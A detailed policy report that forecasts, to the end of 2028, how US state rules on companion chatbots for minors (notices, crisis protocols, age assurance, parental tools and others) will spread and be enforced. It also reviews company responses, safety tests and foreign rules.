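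There is not always a single strictest version. New York's limit on memory, for example, conflicts with Oregon's rule on repeated suicidal talk. A company might reconcile them by discarding memories at the end of each session and escalating only when suicidal talk recurs within a session. That would make the product less safe for some teenagers in both states. The company could also stop serving minors, which would be simpler but would affect far more minors.

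### What prompted companies to act

Companies have already made many changes for teenagers, but most came too early for a state law to be the obvious cause. SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. The table lists the events just before each change and a judgment of what most likely prompted it.

| Company and change | Date | What came before | Most likely cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta restricts chatbot talk with teenagers about romance, suicide and eating disorders | August 2025 | Reuters published Meta's internal chatbot guidelines two weeks earlier | Publicity; strong evidence |
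| OpenAI launches parental controls | September 2025 | The Raine family sued a month earlier | The suit and publicity; fairly strong evidence |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors | November 2025 | Suits, FTC questions and a Senate bill to ban companions for minors | Combined pressure; fairly strong evidence |
| OpenAI begins age prediction in ChatGPT | January 2026 | OpenAI announced it in September 2025; SB 243 took effect in January | The suit and publicity, perhaps hastened by law; moderate evidence |
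| Meta suspends teenagers' access to its AI characters | January 2026 | Criticism since August and an approaching child-safety trial in New Mexico | Mixed; weak evidence for any single cause |
| OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | August 2026 | Negotiations over SB 1119 | Law and company plans together; moderate evidence |

OpenAI promised parental controls in a post about its safeguards on the day the Raines sued the company. A week later it said that it would introduce them within a month, but also that the work was already under way, so the dates alone don't show that the suit led to the controls. The suit probably affected the timing and publicity more than the basic idea. Parents who link their account to a teenager's cannot read the conversations, but they can now set quiet hours, switch off memory or voice, and in some cases receive an alert if the system detects a risk of self-harm.

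OpenAI had also introduced break reminders for all users in early August 2025, before the suit and two months before Newsom signed SB 243. The company may have anticipated the bill, which was already moving through the legislature, but OpenAI had also faced criticism over emotional dependence on ChatGPT. No public evidence shows which mattered more.

In September 2025, OpenAI announced age prediction and stricter rules for teenagers, hours before Adam Raine's father testified to a Senate subcommittee. ChatGPT would no longer flirt with teenagers, or discuss suicide with them even in creative writing. In December the company added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. None of the companion laws in force at the time required an assistant to estimate users' ages.

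Character.AI went further than any state required. On 29 October 2025, it announced that minors would lose open-ended chat by 25 November and would be limited to two hours of it a day until then. The company cited questions from regulators and recent news reports, which supports the view that outside pressure caused the change. SB 243, signed two weeks earlier, required much less, and senators introduced the GUARD Act only the day before the announcement, too late to explain the decision by itself.

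Google's most important early step was to extend Gemini in 2025 to children under 13 whose parents manage their accounts. Parents could switch it off. The move looks like a commercial decision with safeguards added. Google was also testing age estimation for its American users, but the tests covered its products generally, so the chatbot laws are unlikely to have prompted them.

Anthropic has limited Claude to adults since before any state passed a companion chatbot law. In December 2025 it said that its software flags conversations in which users say they are minors, and that staff then review the account and may close it. California's SB 1119 exempts adult-only services, which now gives other companies a reason to copy this approach.

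So far, there is much better evidence that lawsuits and publicity change general-purpose assistants than that statutes do. That may change in 2027, when nine more companion laws and New York's S 9051 take effect. The law firm Fox Rothschild already advises companies with American users to reconsider how they treat minors, because New York's law goes significantly further than the others. To test whether a statute has an effect, an investigator could open identical teenage accounts in Seattle and Houston in January. If hourly reminders started only in Seattle, Washington's law would be the obvious cause. The law would still be the likely cause if reminders started in both cities that month, and those in Houston would be spillover.

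### How age prediction works

OpenAI's system estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day it is used, and patterns of use over time. A user who registered as 22 but asks about tenth-grade homework every weekday at 4 p.m. might receive the version for teenagers. When the estimate is uncertain, OpenAI's policy is to use that version.

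An adult whom the system mistakes for a minor gets the teenage version, which limits graphic violence, sexual or violent role-play, dangerous viral challenges and content that promotes extreme dieting. The adult can restore full access by sending a selfie, or in some cases an identity document, to Persona, an outside company that checks ages. Software that estimates age from a face is commonly wrong by two or three years, which is enough to mistake a 19-year-old for a minor but not a 45-year-old.

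Companies have published little about how often they misjudge users' ages. In 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's system had at one point mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. At that rate, an assistant with ten million teenage users would give about 1.2 million of them the adult version. The figure may be out of date, and it excludes adults mistaken for minors.

Mistaking adults for teenagers can affect many people even when the error is rare. Suppose an assistant correctly places 8.8 million teenagers in its restricted teenage version but also places 2% of its 200 million adult users there. Those four million adults would make up 31% of the people in that version.

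Age prediction is better than trusting a birth date because it can catch teenagers who lie. It also uses information the company already holds, so most adults never have to show ID. But the company must analyze everyone's behavior to find the minority who are children. Teenagers can avoid it by using a parent's account, and probably by chatting without an account.

### Whether the safeguards hold

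Soon after OpenAI launched its parental controls, *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler got around them in about five minutes by logging out and creating a new account on the same computer. An alert about a test conversation on self-harm took about a day to reach the parent's account. This was one journalist's test of a new product, but it exposed a basic limit, since the controls protect an account and a teenager can have more than one.

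In November 2025 Common Sense Media and Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm lab published tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The chatbots often responded well to a single explicit message about suicide or self-harm. In longer, more realistic conversations they missed warning signs, strayed off topic, or offered general advice when a teenager needed urgent help. The testers concluded that teenagers should not rely on any of the four for mental health support.

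That result matters for the state laws because most crisis protocols focus on recognizing explicit statements and showing a hotline number. A company could comply with such a law and still fail the longer test. For example, a user named Leah might mention on Monday that she has stopped eating lunch, on Tuesday that she is giving away her guitar, and on Thursday that nobody will have to worry about her much longer. No single message asks for help with suicide, but by Thursday a competent counselor would be alarmed.

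An earlier experiment by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, provides a rough baseline. In 2025 its researchers repeatedly sent OpenAI's model 60 prompts about subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, and judged 53% of 1,200 responses harmful. They used the developer interface, which lacks some of the ChatGPT app's protections, so the figure does not measure what a teenager would have seen. They also found harmful replies when they posed as 13-year-olds in the app.

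Brewster and colleagues tested 25 chatbots with simulated teenage health crises and reported in 2025 that general-purpose assistants were much more likely than companion chatbots to respond appropriately and refer the user to help. Moving teenagers from companions to assistants could therefore make them safer in an emergency, although no state intended to move them, but it might not help teenagers who become attached to the assistant instead.

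The newest evidence is Common Sense Media's October 2026 criticism of ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI can fix specific failures quickly, so a poor result in October is weak evidence about the product in December. The organization also campaigns for stricter laws, which is a reason for others to repeat its tests.

None of these tests shows how much the safeguards changed, because the testers used different prompts, accounts and definitions of harm. A better test would run the same long conversations on teenage and adult accounts before and after a change. It would also count refusals of harmless requests, because a chatbot that ends every conversation about sadness could score well on safety while failing to answer a lonely teenager.

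### Rules abroad

Foreign governments are pushing companies toward some of the same designs as American state laws, which makes the effect of the state laws harder to isolate. Foreign rules can also make it more attractive to offer a single version of a chatbot across markets, since a company that has already built age checks for Australia will spend less to use them in Colorado.

Australia has gone furthest among the English-speaking countries on age checks. Since March 2026, industry codes enforced by its eSafety Commissioner have required services, including AI companions, to keep minors away from sexual content and material that encourages self-harm. Companies may have to check users' ages to comply, and breaches carry penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The codes are separate from the country's minimum age of 16 for social media accounts.

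The European Union's AI Act is closer to the mildest state rules. Since August 2026 it has required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. It also prohibits AI that exploits children's vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm. That prohibition could cover extreme emotional manipulation, but it is much less specific than Washington's list of eight techniques.

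China's internet regulator proposed stricter rules for human-like AI in December 2025. The draft would require a reminder after two hours of continuous use, a human to take over when a user threatens suicide, and a guardian's consent before a minor uses an emotional companion. Few American companies offer their assistants in China, so these rules are unlikely to change ChatGPT or Gemini directly. However, Chinese developers of companion apps also sell to Americans.

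Britain's Online Safety Act has a gap like the one in some American laws. It covers chatbots that search the web, let users share content with one another, or produce pornography, but a chatbot that only talks privately with one user can fall outside it. In February 2026 the government said it would close that gap by making all chatbot providers follow the act's duties on illegal content. Those duties would apply to general-purpose assistants whether or not they count as companions.

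## Forecasts for each rule to the end of 2028

All twelve companion-chatbot laws contain a non-human disclosure and a crisis protocol, so those two rules need eight more states to count as having spread. The other seven kinds of rule appear in fewer laws, so each needs more than eight.

Each forecast starts from an adoption rate, calculated by simple arithmetic. It is then adjusted, by judgment, for the risk that courts block the rule, what Congress may do, political opposition and the cost to companies. All the probabilities are original estimates, except where the text names another forecaster.

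### The projection for chatbot laws

In 2026, ten of the 48 states without a companion-chatbot law passed one, a rate of 20.8%, which left 38. If the same share of the remaining states acts each year, about eight will join in 2027 and six in 2028:

12 + 38(1 − (38/48)²) = 26.2.

Other assumptions give different totals.

| Assumption for 2027 and 2028 | States with a law at the end of 2028 |
| --- | --- |
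| The 2026 rate continues | 26.2 |
| The same, but four states can act only in 2027 | 26.6 |
| Harris and Trump states each keep their own 2026 rate | 24.9 |
| The rate halves | 19.5 |
| The rate falls by three-quarters | 15.9 |
| The rate falls to 3%, about that of design codes | 14.2 |
| Congress overrides all state AI laws, with no exception for child safety | None enforceable |

The four states in the second row, Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota, hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so the rate among states with a session in 2026 was 10 in 44. These four have only one regular session before the end of 2028. If a chatbot bill fails in Texas next spring, its sponsors must wait until 2029 unless the governor calls a special session. The first correction raises the forecast, and the second lowers it by nearly as much. North Dakota's legislators have begun to prepare. The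 North Dakota Legislative Council's *Artificial Intelligence Impacts on Children* (2026) gave a committee background on chatbots and existing state laws in August.

Splitting the states by party lowers the forecast total slightly, because Harris states have been passing laws at a higher rate and only eleven of them still lack one. In 2026, six of the 17 Harris states without a law passed one, compared with four of the 31 Trump states.

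The rate has to stay above about 11% a year to reach twenty states. If it halves, the chance of reaching twenty is close to 50%.

Congress could make the number of states adopting each rule irrelevant. If it required notices and hotline referrals, those two rules would become national law, whether or not states could set stricter rules. But if Congress overrode state laws without passing chatbot rules of its own, every kind of rule would stall.

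### Testing the method on older rules

The next table applies the same formula to earlier online child-safety rules, using only what a forecaster would have known at the time. Each projection assumes that the adoption rate from the year just ended continues for two years. The actual totals for 2026 cover only part of the year, ending between July and September.

| Rule and starting date | Rate in the year just ended | Projected total two years later | Actual total |
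| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pornography age checks, end of 2023 | 14% | 19 | 25 |
| Pornography age checks, end of 2024 | 26% | 33 | 27 |
| Design codes, end of 2023 | 0% | 1 | 4 |
| Design codes, end of 2024 | 2% | 4 | 5 or 6 |
| Social media consent, end of 2023 | 10% | 14 | 10 |
| Social media consent, end of 2024 | 9% | 16 | 10 to 16 |

The formula's forecasts miss by about four states on average. Both forecasts for the pornography rule, the only rule to pass twenty states, were off by about six. One was too low when adoption was about to speed up, and the other was too high when the willing states were running out. An error of up to six would put chatbot laws in 20 to 32 states, with the threshold at the bottom of that range.

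The design-code projections were wrong by fewer states but would have been more misleading. At the end of 2023, a forecaster would have seen a year with no adoptions and concluded that the idea had stalled, just before Maryland, Nebraska and Vermont adopted it. A rule with only one adopter now, such as California's audit requirement, may also be about to spread.

The formula has a different weakness for consent laws, because it predicts enactment, not whether the laws will be in force. It projected that 14 states would enact one by the end of 2025. Ten had done so, and by July 2026 injunctions had left only four of those laws fully enforceable.

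The test covers only three rules, all of which became prominent enough for someone to track. It therefore gives a rough estimate of the size of the errors, but it can't establish whether the method is biased.

### From a projection to a probability

If each of the 38 remaining states decided independently at the 2026 rate, at least eight would adopt within two years 99% of the time. At half that rate the chance is 48%, and at a quarter it is 3%. The forecast for notices gives those three rates weights of 45%, 35% and 20%:

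0.45 × 99% + 0.35 × 48% + 0.20 × 3% ≈ 62%.

The forecast gives more weight to continued rapid adoption for a few reasons. Adoption of the pornography rule accelerated in its second full year. Legislators can now copy a dozen texts, and every legislature meets in 2027. In November, candidates of both parties also campaigned on children's use of chatbots.

In nine states without a companion-chatbot law, a bill on the subject passed at least one chamber in 2026: Arizona, Illinois, Maine, Maryland, Michigan, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania, Utah and Virginia. Eight new states would be enough, but most of those bills died. Michigan's SB 760 was still pending in November, but it may not require regular notices. Gluck and Fryc list none among its requirements.

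The main reason to expect a slowdown is that the most willing states have probably already acted. Some legislators may also wait until a court rules on New York's S 9051, even though the court is more likely to strike down another part of it than the notices.

The risks of injunctions and of a federal override without replacement rules together lower the probability by about four points, to 58%. Congress has perhaps a 25% chance of enacting a notice rule for chatbots by the end of 2028. Applying that chance to the 42% of cases in which the states fall short gives a total of 58% + 0.25 × 42%, or about 69%, which rounds to 70%.

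### The nine forecasts

The other eight forecasts follow the same steps but rely more on judgment because those rules have fewer adopters. Each row of probabilities adds up to 100%.

| Rule | States now | Closest precedent | Main obstacle | Spreads | Partial | Stalls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-human disclosure | 12 | Social media warning labels | Willing states running out | 70% | 25% | 5% |
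| Crisis protocol | 12 | None close | Willing states running out | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Limits on sexual content | 8 to 11 | Pornography age checks | Vague wording on romance | 55% | 35% | 10% |
| Limits on manipulation and engagement | 9 to 11 | Limits on addictive feeds | First Amendment | 40% | 45% | 15% |
| Parental tools | 7 or 8 | Parental consent for social media | Laws that leave them out | 25% | 55% | 20% |
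| Age assurance | 3 or 4 | App-store age checks | Privacy and adults' access to speech | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Risk assessment and audit | 1 | Design codes | Cost; First Amendment | 4% | 8% | 88% |
| Exclusion of minors | 1 | Minimum ages for social media | First Amendment | 6% | 9% | 85% |
| Private right of action | 3 or more | Illinois's biometric privacy law | Business opposition | 3% | 12% | 85% |

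#### Non-human disclosure

Warning labels for social media are the nearest precedent, and they have reached only four states. But notices carry less legal risk than those labels and are the cheapest rule to obey. The three-hour reminder will probably be the version that spreads, though some states may also require hourly notices for minors. A few may follow the Oklahoma bill that called for a notice every thirty minutes.

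#### Crisis protocols

No state has adopted one of these two rules for companion chatbots without the other, so their forecasts are the same and will probably both be right or both be wrong. Crisis protocols have a little more political appeal because they respond directly to the deaths that legislators discuss at hearings. They also have slightly more legal risk because some versions restrict what a chatbot may say about suicide. Most new laws will probably require only reasonable efforts and a hotline number. Oregon's requirement to do more for a user who keeps bringing up suicide is one of the most useful provisions in any of the laws, but it is unlikely to reach ten states.

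#### Limits on sexual content

Hardly any legislator wants to defend sexual chatbots for children. The forecast is lower than the one for notices only because fewer states have this rule now, so it needs nine to twelve more to reach twenty. Of the ten states that passed companion-chatbot laws in 2026, only Rhode Island clearly left the rule out. If new states follow that pattern, twenty states will have the rule once there are about 23 chatbot laws in total.

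Federal law could also help here. The House's KIDS Act would require policies against sexual exploitation, and the GUARD Act would go further by imposing criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act unanimously in April, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by his office.

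#### Limits on manipulation and engagement

Up to eleven states have some limit of this kind, about as many as limit sexual content, but companies have more reason to sue over these limits. New York's ban on flattery will probably be the first to reach a judge. If it were struck down, Nebraska would still count because of its narrow ban on unpredictable rewards, and New York would too if another part of its list survived. Lawsuits therefore threaten the strict versions more than the number of states with some limit.

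A defeat for New York could still deter legislators elsewhere. Virginia has found one way to reduce that risk. Its legislature carried two chatbot bills over to 2027 and sent them to the Joint Commission on Technology and Science for study. The commission's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) advises legislators to target design features rather than content, and to review a law's effects once it is in force. One of the bills, SB 796, would curb emotional dependence among users of all ages and has passed the state senate, according to Public Citizen.

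If these rules spread, twenty states would probably ban chatbots from giving children unpredictable rewards, like those of a slot machine. Perhaps half of those states would also ban chatbots from pleading with a child who tries to end a conversation.

#### Parental tools

Parental tools are popular and legally safe when they are optional, but they get only a 25% chance because legislators often forget them or leave them to companies. Of the ten states that acted in 2026, six or seven included them. Even if states kept acting at that pace and the same share included the tools, only about 17 states would have them by the end of 2028. States with existing laws could add the tools by amendment, as California did, and Congress could pass the CHATBOT Act, which is largely about parental control. Still, partial spread is by far the most likely result.

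#### Age assurance

Forecasts for this rule depend heavily on whether it spreads like age checks for pornography or slows like those for app stores. Chatbots resemble app stores more, because adults mostly use them for lawful, ordinary things. But states keep passing stronger online age-verification laws despite the legal pushback, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*.

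Most of the 10% is the chance of a federal requirement. In June the White House was offering Congress federal child-safety laws in exchange for an override of state AI laws, and *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) lists federal age verification as part of the package. A requirement that covered only pornography or social media would not count.

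#### Risk assessment and audit

California is the only state known to require both for companion chatbots. The first audit isn't due until 1 January 2029, the day after the forecasts end, so legislators who copy the requirement before then will do so on faith or because they trust California, without seeing any results. A few states will probably copy it anyway. Partial spread gets 8% rather than 1% because design codes went from one adopter at the end of 2023 to at least five by 2026. Adoption by twenty states would far exceed what that history suggests.

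#### Exclusion of minors

New York has one narrow exclusion, a part of its 2026 budget legislation that Public Citizen describes as a ban on companion chatbots for minors on social media platforms. It has attracted much less attention than S 9051, which also comes close to a ban in practice but counts under manipulation because it regulates features.

A blanket ban has more support in Congress than in most legislatures. The GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, passed committee unanimously, which is unusual for so strict a bill. But bills that pass committee unanimously often don't become law, and a ban would have a high risk of losing in court. Nearly all of the 6% forecast comes from the chance of a federal law.

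#### Private right of action

All three states known to let individuals sue under a companion-chatbot law voted for Harris in 2024, and the 19 states she won are too few for this right to spread. States that voted for Trump would have to join, but their legislators have mostly left enforcement to attorneys general. Michigan could be an exception, because SB 760 would allow private suits. A congressional committee removed the right to sue from the Youth AI Privacy Act. Ten states could conceivably allow private suits after the Democratic gains in November, which is the main reason for the 12% forecast.

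### Whether anyone will enforce them

There is about an 80% chance that at least one attorney general or other public official will bring a case under a chatbot-specific statute by the end of 2028. A filed suit, a fine or an announced settlement would count, but a letter or an investigation would not.

Cases under COPPA, the 1998 law on children's data, have averaged 1.6 a year. At that rate, two years would bring an average of 3.2 cases, and the chance of none would be *e*^−3.2, or about 4%. The chance of no case is higher under the new state laws, because nine of the twelve take effect in 2027, some in July, and an investigation can easily last longer than the time that remains. Texas waited thirteen years to bring its first suit under its biometric law.

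New York is the most likely place for the first case. Its law carries high penalties, and its attorney general helped develop it. The state will also have a public website where residents can file complaints about chatbot companies, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum told Bloomberg Government that companies would need to watch enforcement actions as well as new laws.

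The next table gives a forecast for each rule. One complaint can cite several rules, so the probabilities overlap. The last column gives the expected effect on assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

| Rule | Public enforcement by the end of 2028 | Expected effect on general-purpose assistants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-human disclosure | 45% | Small: regular reminders on teenage accounts, in most states |
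| Crisis protocol | 50% | Small: most already refer users to hotlines, but they will publish more figures |
| Limits on sexual content | 45% | Small: teenage versions already restrict it |
| Limits on manipulation and engagement | 45% | Moderate: fewer pleas to stay everywhere, and a colder assistant in New York |
| Parental tools | 15% | Moderate: assistants with weak controls will improve them |
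| Age assurance | 35% | Large: more age prediction, and more adults who have to prove their age |
| Risk assessment and audit | 10% | Small: mostly internal documents that users never see |
| Exclusion of minors | 10% | Small for the largest assistants, larger for small companion apps |
| Private right of action | Not applicable | Indirect: more cautious designs and more settlements |

There is about a 90% chance that at least one private suit will rely on a chatbot statute by the end of 2028. California's SB 243 has allowed such suits since January 2026, and lawyers who already have a case against a chatbot company can add a claim under it.

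Crisis protocols have a slightly higher chance of enforcement than notices, even though notices are easy to test. An attorney general with limited staff will probably choose a case about a suicidal child over one about a missing notice, and might then add the missing notice to the complaint. Parental tools score so low for a similar reason, since a poor settings page rarely makes anyone angry enough to sue.

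Age assurance is the rule most likely to change assistants without spreading to other states. New York's rule alone may be enough, because a company cannot give adults there the full product without checking their ages. Once the company has built a system for this, identifying teenagers in other states adds little cost.

These effects need forecasts that can fail. The following cover the four most-used assistants in Pew's 2025 survey, ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI and Copilot, as they work in December 2028:

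- At least two show repeated AI reminders to teenage accounts in a state that does not require them: 60%.
- At least three estimate or verify users' ages in a state with no such rule for chatbots: 75%.
- At least one gives New York minors fewer features than minors in Pennsylvania, or shuts them out: 55%.
- At least one applies a default daily time limit to teenagers outside California: 15%.

The figure for time limits is low because they cost a company far more than reminders do.

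### What other forecasters expected

No forecasting site or prediction market appears to have a question on how many states will adopt a chatbot law. The closest published forecast of state adoption is Metaculus' *Before 2026, how many US states will pass legislation regulating deepfakes?* (2024). Seven forecasters gave a median of 31.4 states, with the middle half of their distribution between 24.5 and 38.8. More than 40 states had passed some kind of deepfake law by the end of 2025, so the forecasters underestimated how quickly a popular AI rule could spread. This is one case with few participants, and many different laws count as "regulating deepfakes", but it is still a reason not to lower the forecast for notices much below 70%.

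Markets on federal legislation are more numerous.

- In April 2026, traders on Kalshi gave the Kids Online Safety Act a 21% chance of becoming law before 2027, according to PredictMarketCap (2026).
- In June, a $100 stake on the same outcome at Coinbase would have paid $666, which implies about 15%.
- Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* stood at 24% in March 2026, down from 38% on Manifold the previous November.
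- Another question on Manifold, about a federal moratorium on most state AI rules before 2030, stood at 34% in December 2025.
- Octagon AI (2026) reported a market price of 9.1% for a federal law in 2026 restricting children's access to social media. Its own model gave 5.8%.

The first two are broadly consistent with a 25% chance of a federal notice rule by the end of 2028. Under Coinbase's terms, any law that makes platforms provide safeguards specifically for minors would count, so the KIDS Act would probably qualify even if it passed under another name. Traders were considering a few months. The forecast here covers two more years, but it also requires the law to cover chatbots.

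The preemption markets give the states much worse odds than the forecast above, which puts the chance that Congress cancels their chatbot rules without replacing the notices at only about 4%. Most of the gap arises because the markets cover a wider range of outcomes. Manifold's first question would resolve yes if Congress overrode only a narrow class of AI laws, and its second would resolve yes even if Congress only attached a condition to federal funding. Neither requires the override to reach child safety, which earlier proposals exempted. Both prices also predate the midterms.

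None of these prices deserves much weight. The Manifold markets had between five and thirteen traders, and Coinbase had recorded no trades of its own. Prices for the same bill can also differ widely between markets. Prediction Hunt's *Defiance Act Falls to 36% as House Judiciary Stalls for 10 Months* found one federal bill on deepfakes priced at 65% on Kalshi and 7% on Polymarket.

One outside forecast concerned chatbots and children. Good Judgment Open's *In 2026, will the proponent of the California AI Companion Chatbot Safety Act … collect enough signatures?* (2025) covered OpenAI's ballot measure. By February 2026, forecasters put the chance of enough signatures at 35.7%. OpenAI and Common Sense Media later halted the campaign, so the forecasters were right to consider success less likely than not.

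Analysts have mostly predicted the direction of change without giving numbers. Eichen and Leong expect chatbot regulation to become a mainstream concern for companies' compliance staff. After the midterms, Hashim judged strong AI legislation much more likely and noted that Democrats had won the governorships of Texas and Georgia (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026). Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). These predictions fit a forecast that the common rules will keep spreading.

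Lawyers following Congress have been more cautious. Crowell & Moring's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms* (2026) called the KIDS Act's prospects uncertain after its Senate critics declared it "dead". A new Congress may revive the chatbot provisions, but because of that history, the federal route has only a 25% chance in this forecast.

### What could upset the forecasts

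A formula based on last year's adoptions can't account for a shock. Further child deaths would have to be unusual to change the forecasts much, because the 2026 rate already reflects a year in which legislators constantly heard about such deaths. A case might be unusual because it involved many children at once, or because internal documents showed that the company knew of the danger. It would probably do more to spread exclusion rules and private suits than notices, since a legislature that already has the mild rules needs something stronger to vote for.

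A Supreme Court decision in the Ohio parental-consent case could have a large effect in either direction, but it may not come until the summer of 2028, when most legislatures have adjourned for the year. A ruling that late would affect which laws judges block before December more than how many states pass one. A defeat for Ohio would threaten age-assurance and exclusion rules most. A victory would give those rules limited help by the end of 2028, because legislators could not act on it until 2029. The notice rules should survive either result.

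Companies could also reduce the demand for new laws. If OpenAI settled with Florida and the eight states that sued it in October, and agreed to apply the main protections nationwide, a legislator in Ohio or Missouri might see less reason to pursue a chatbot bill. Teenagers would then be better protected even though no more states had passed laws. Conversely, more states could pass laws without better protecting children if children moved from chatbots to something outside the laws' definitions, such as an AI agent that plays games with them and rarely chats.

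Errors will also cluster, because states do not decide independently, although the calculation assumes they do once the adoption rate is fixed. Spreading the weight over three adoption rates accounts for some of this clustering, but probably not enough.

### Resolution and scoring

Anyone should be able to settle each forecast from statutes and court records on 31 December 2028. A few rules are needed for awkward cases:

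- A state counts if its law applies the rule to companion chatbots, by name or as part of a wider class. Laws limited to toys, mental-health chatbots or business transactions do not count.
- Mild and strict versions count equally, and so do binding regulations issued under a chatbot statute.
- If a court blocks part of a rule, the state still counts as long as it can enforce another part of the same kind.
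- An injunction that protects only some companies counts as a block if it covers the maker of ChatGPT, Gemini or Meta AI.
- A state that agrees not to enforce its law in return for federal money still counts, because the law remains in force.
- A federal rule counts only if it covers companion chatbots and no court has blocked it.

Tennessee shows why the counts must be based on the text of the laws. Public Citizen lists two chatbot laws there, including one that makes it unlawful to train a chatbot to be manipulative, but Tobey and colleagues leave the state out of their twelve, and the starting counts omit it too. If Tennessee's statutes meet the test for a rule, the state will count toward that rule in 2028, and the rule's starting count will have been one state too low.

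Each forecast of spread, partial spread or stall gets a Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened:

score = Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability given to an outcome and *o*ᵢ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. For the notices, with probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, the score would be 0.16 if they spread, 1.06 if they spread partially and 1.46 if they stall. Someone who knew nothing and gave each outcome a third would score 0.67 whatever happened.

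The average score over the nine rules should therefore be well below 0.67. That threshold is easy to beat, because three of the nine rules are very likely to stall, as anyone could guess. The four rules in the middle of the table, from sexual content to age assurance, will test the method better. The score for forecasts with only two outcomes, such as enforcement, is (*p* − *o*)², so a constant guess of 50% scores 0.25.

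The first useful check comes at the end of 2027. Twelve states have a chatbot law, and by then the number would reach twenty at the 2026 rate, sixteen at half that rate, and fourteen at a quarter of it. If the total is eighteen or more, the chance that notices spread by the deadline should rise to about 90%. If it is fourteen or fewer and Congress has not acted, the chance should fall to about 25%, nearly all of it from the possibility of a federal law.
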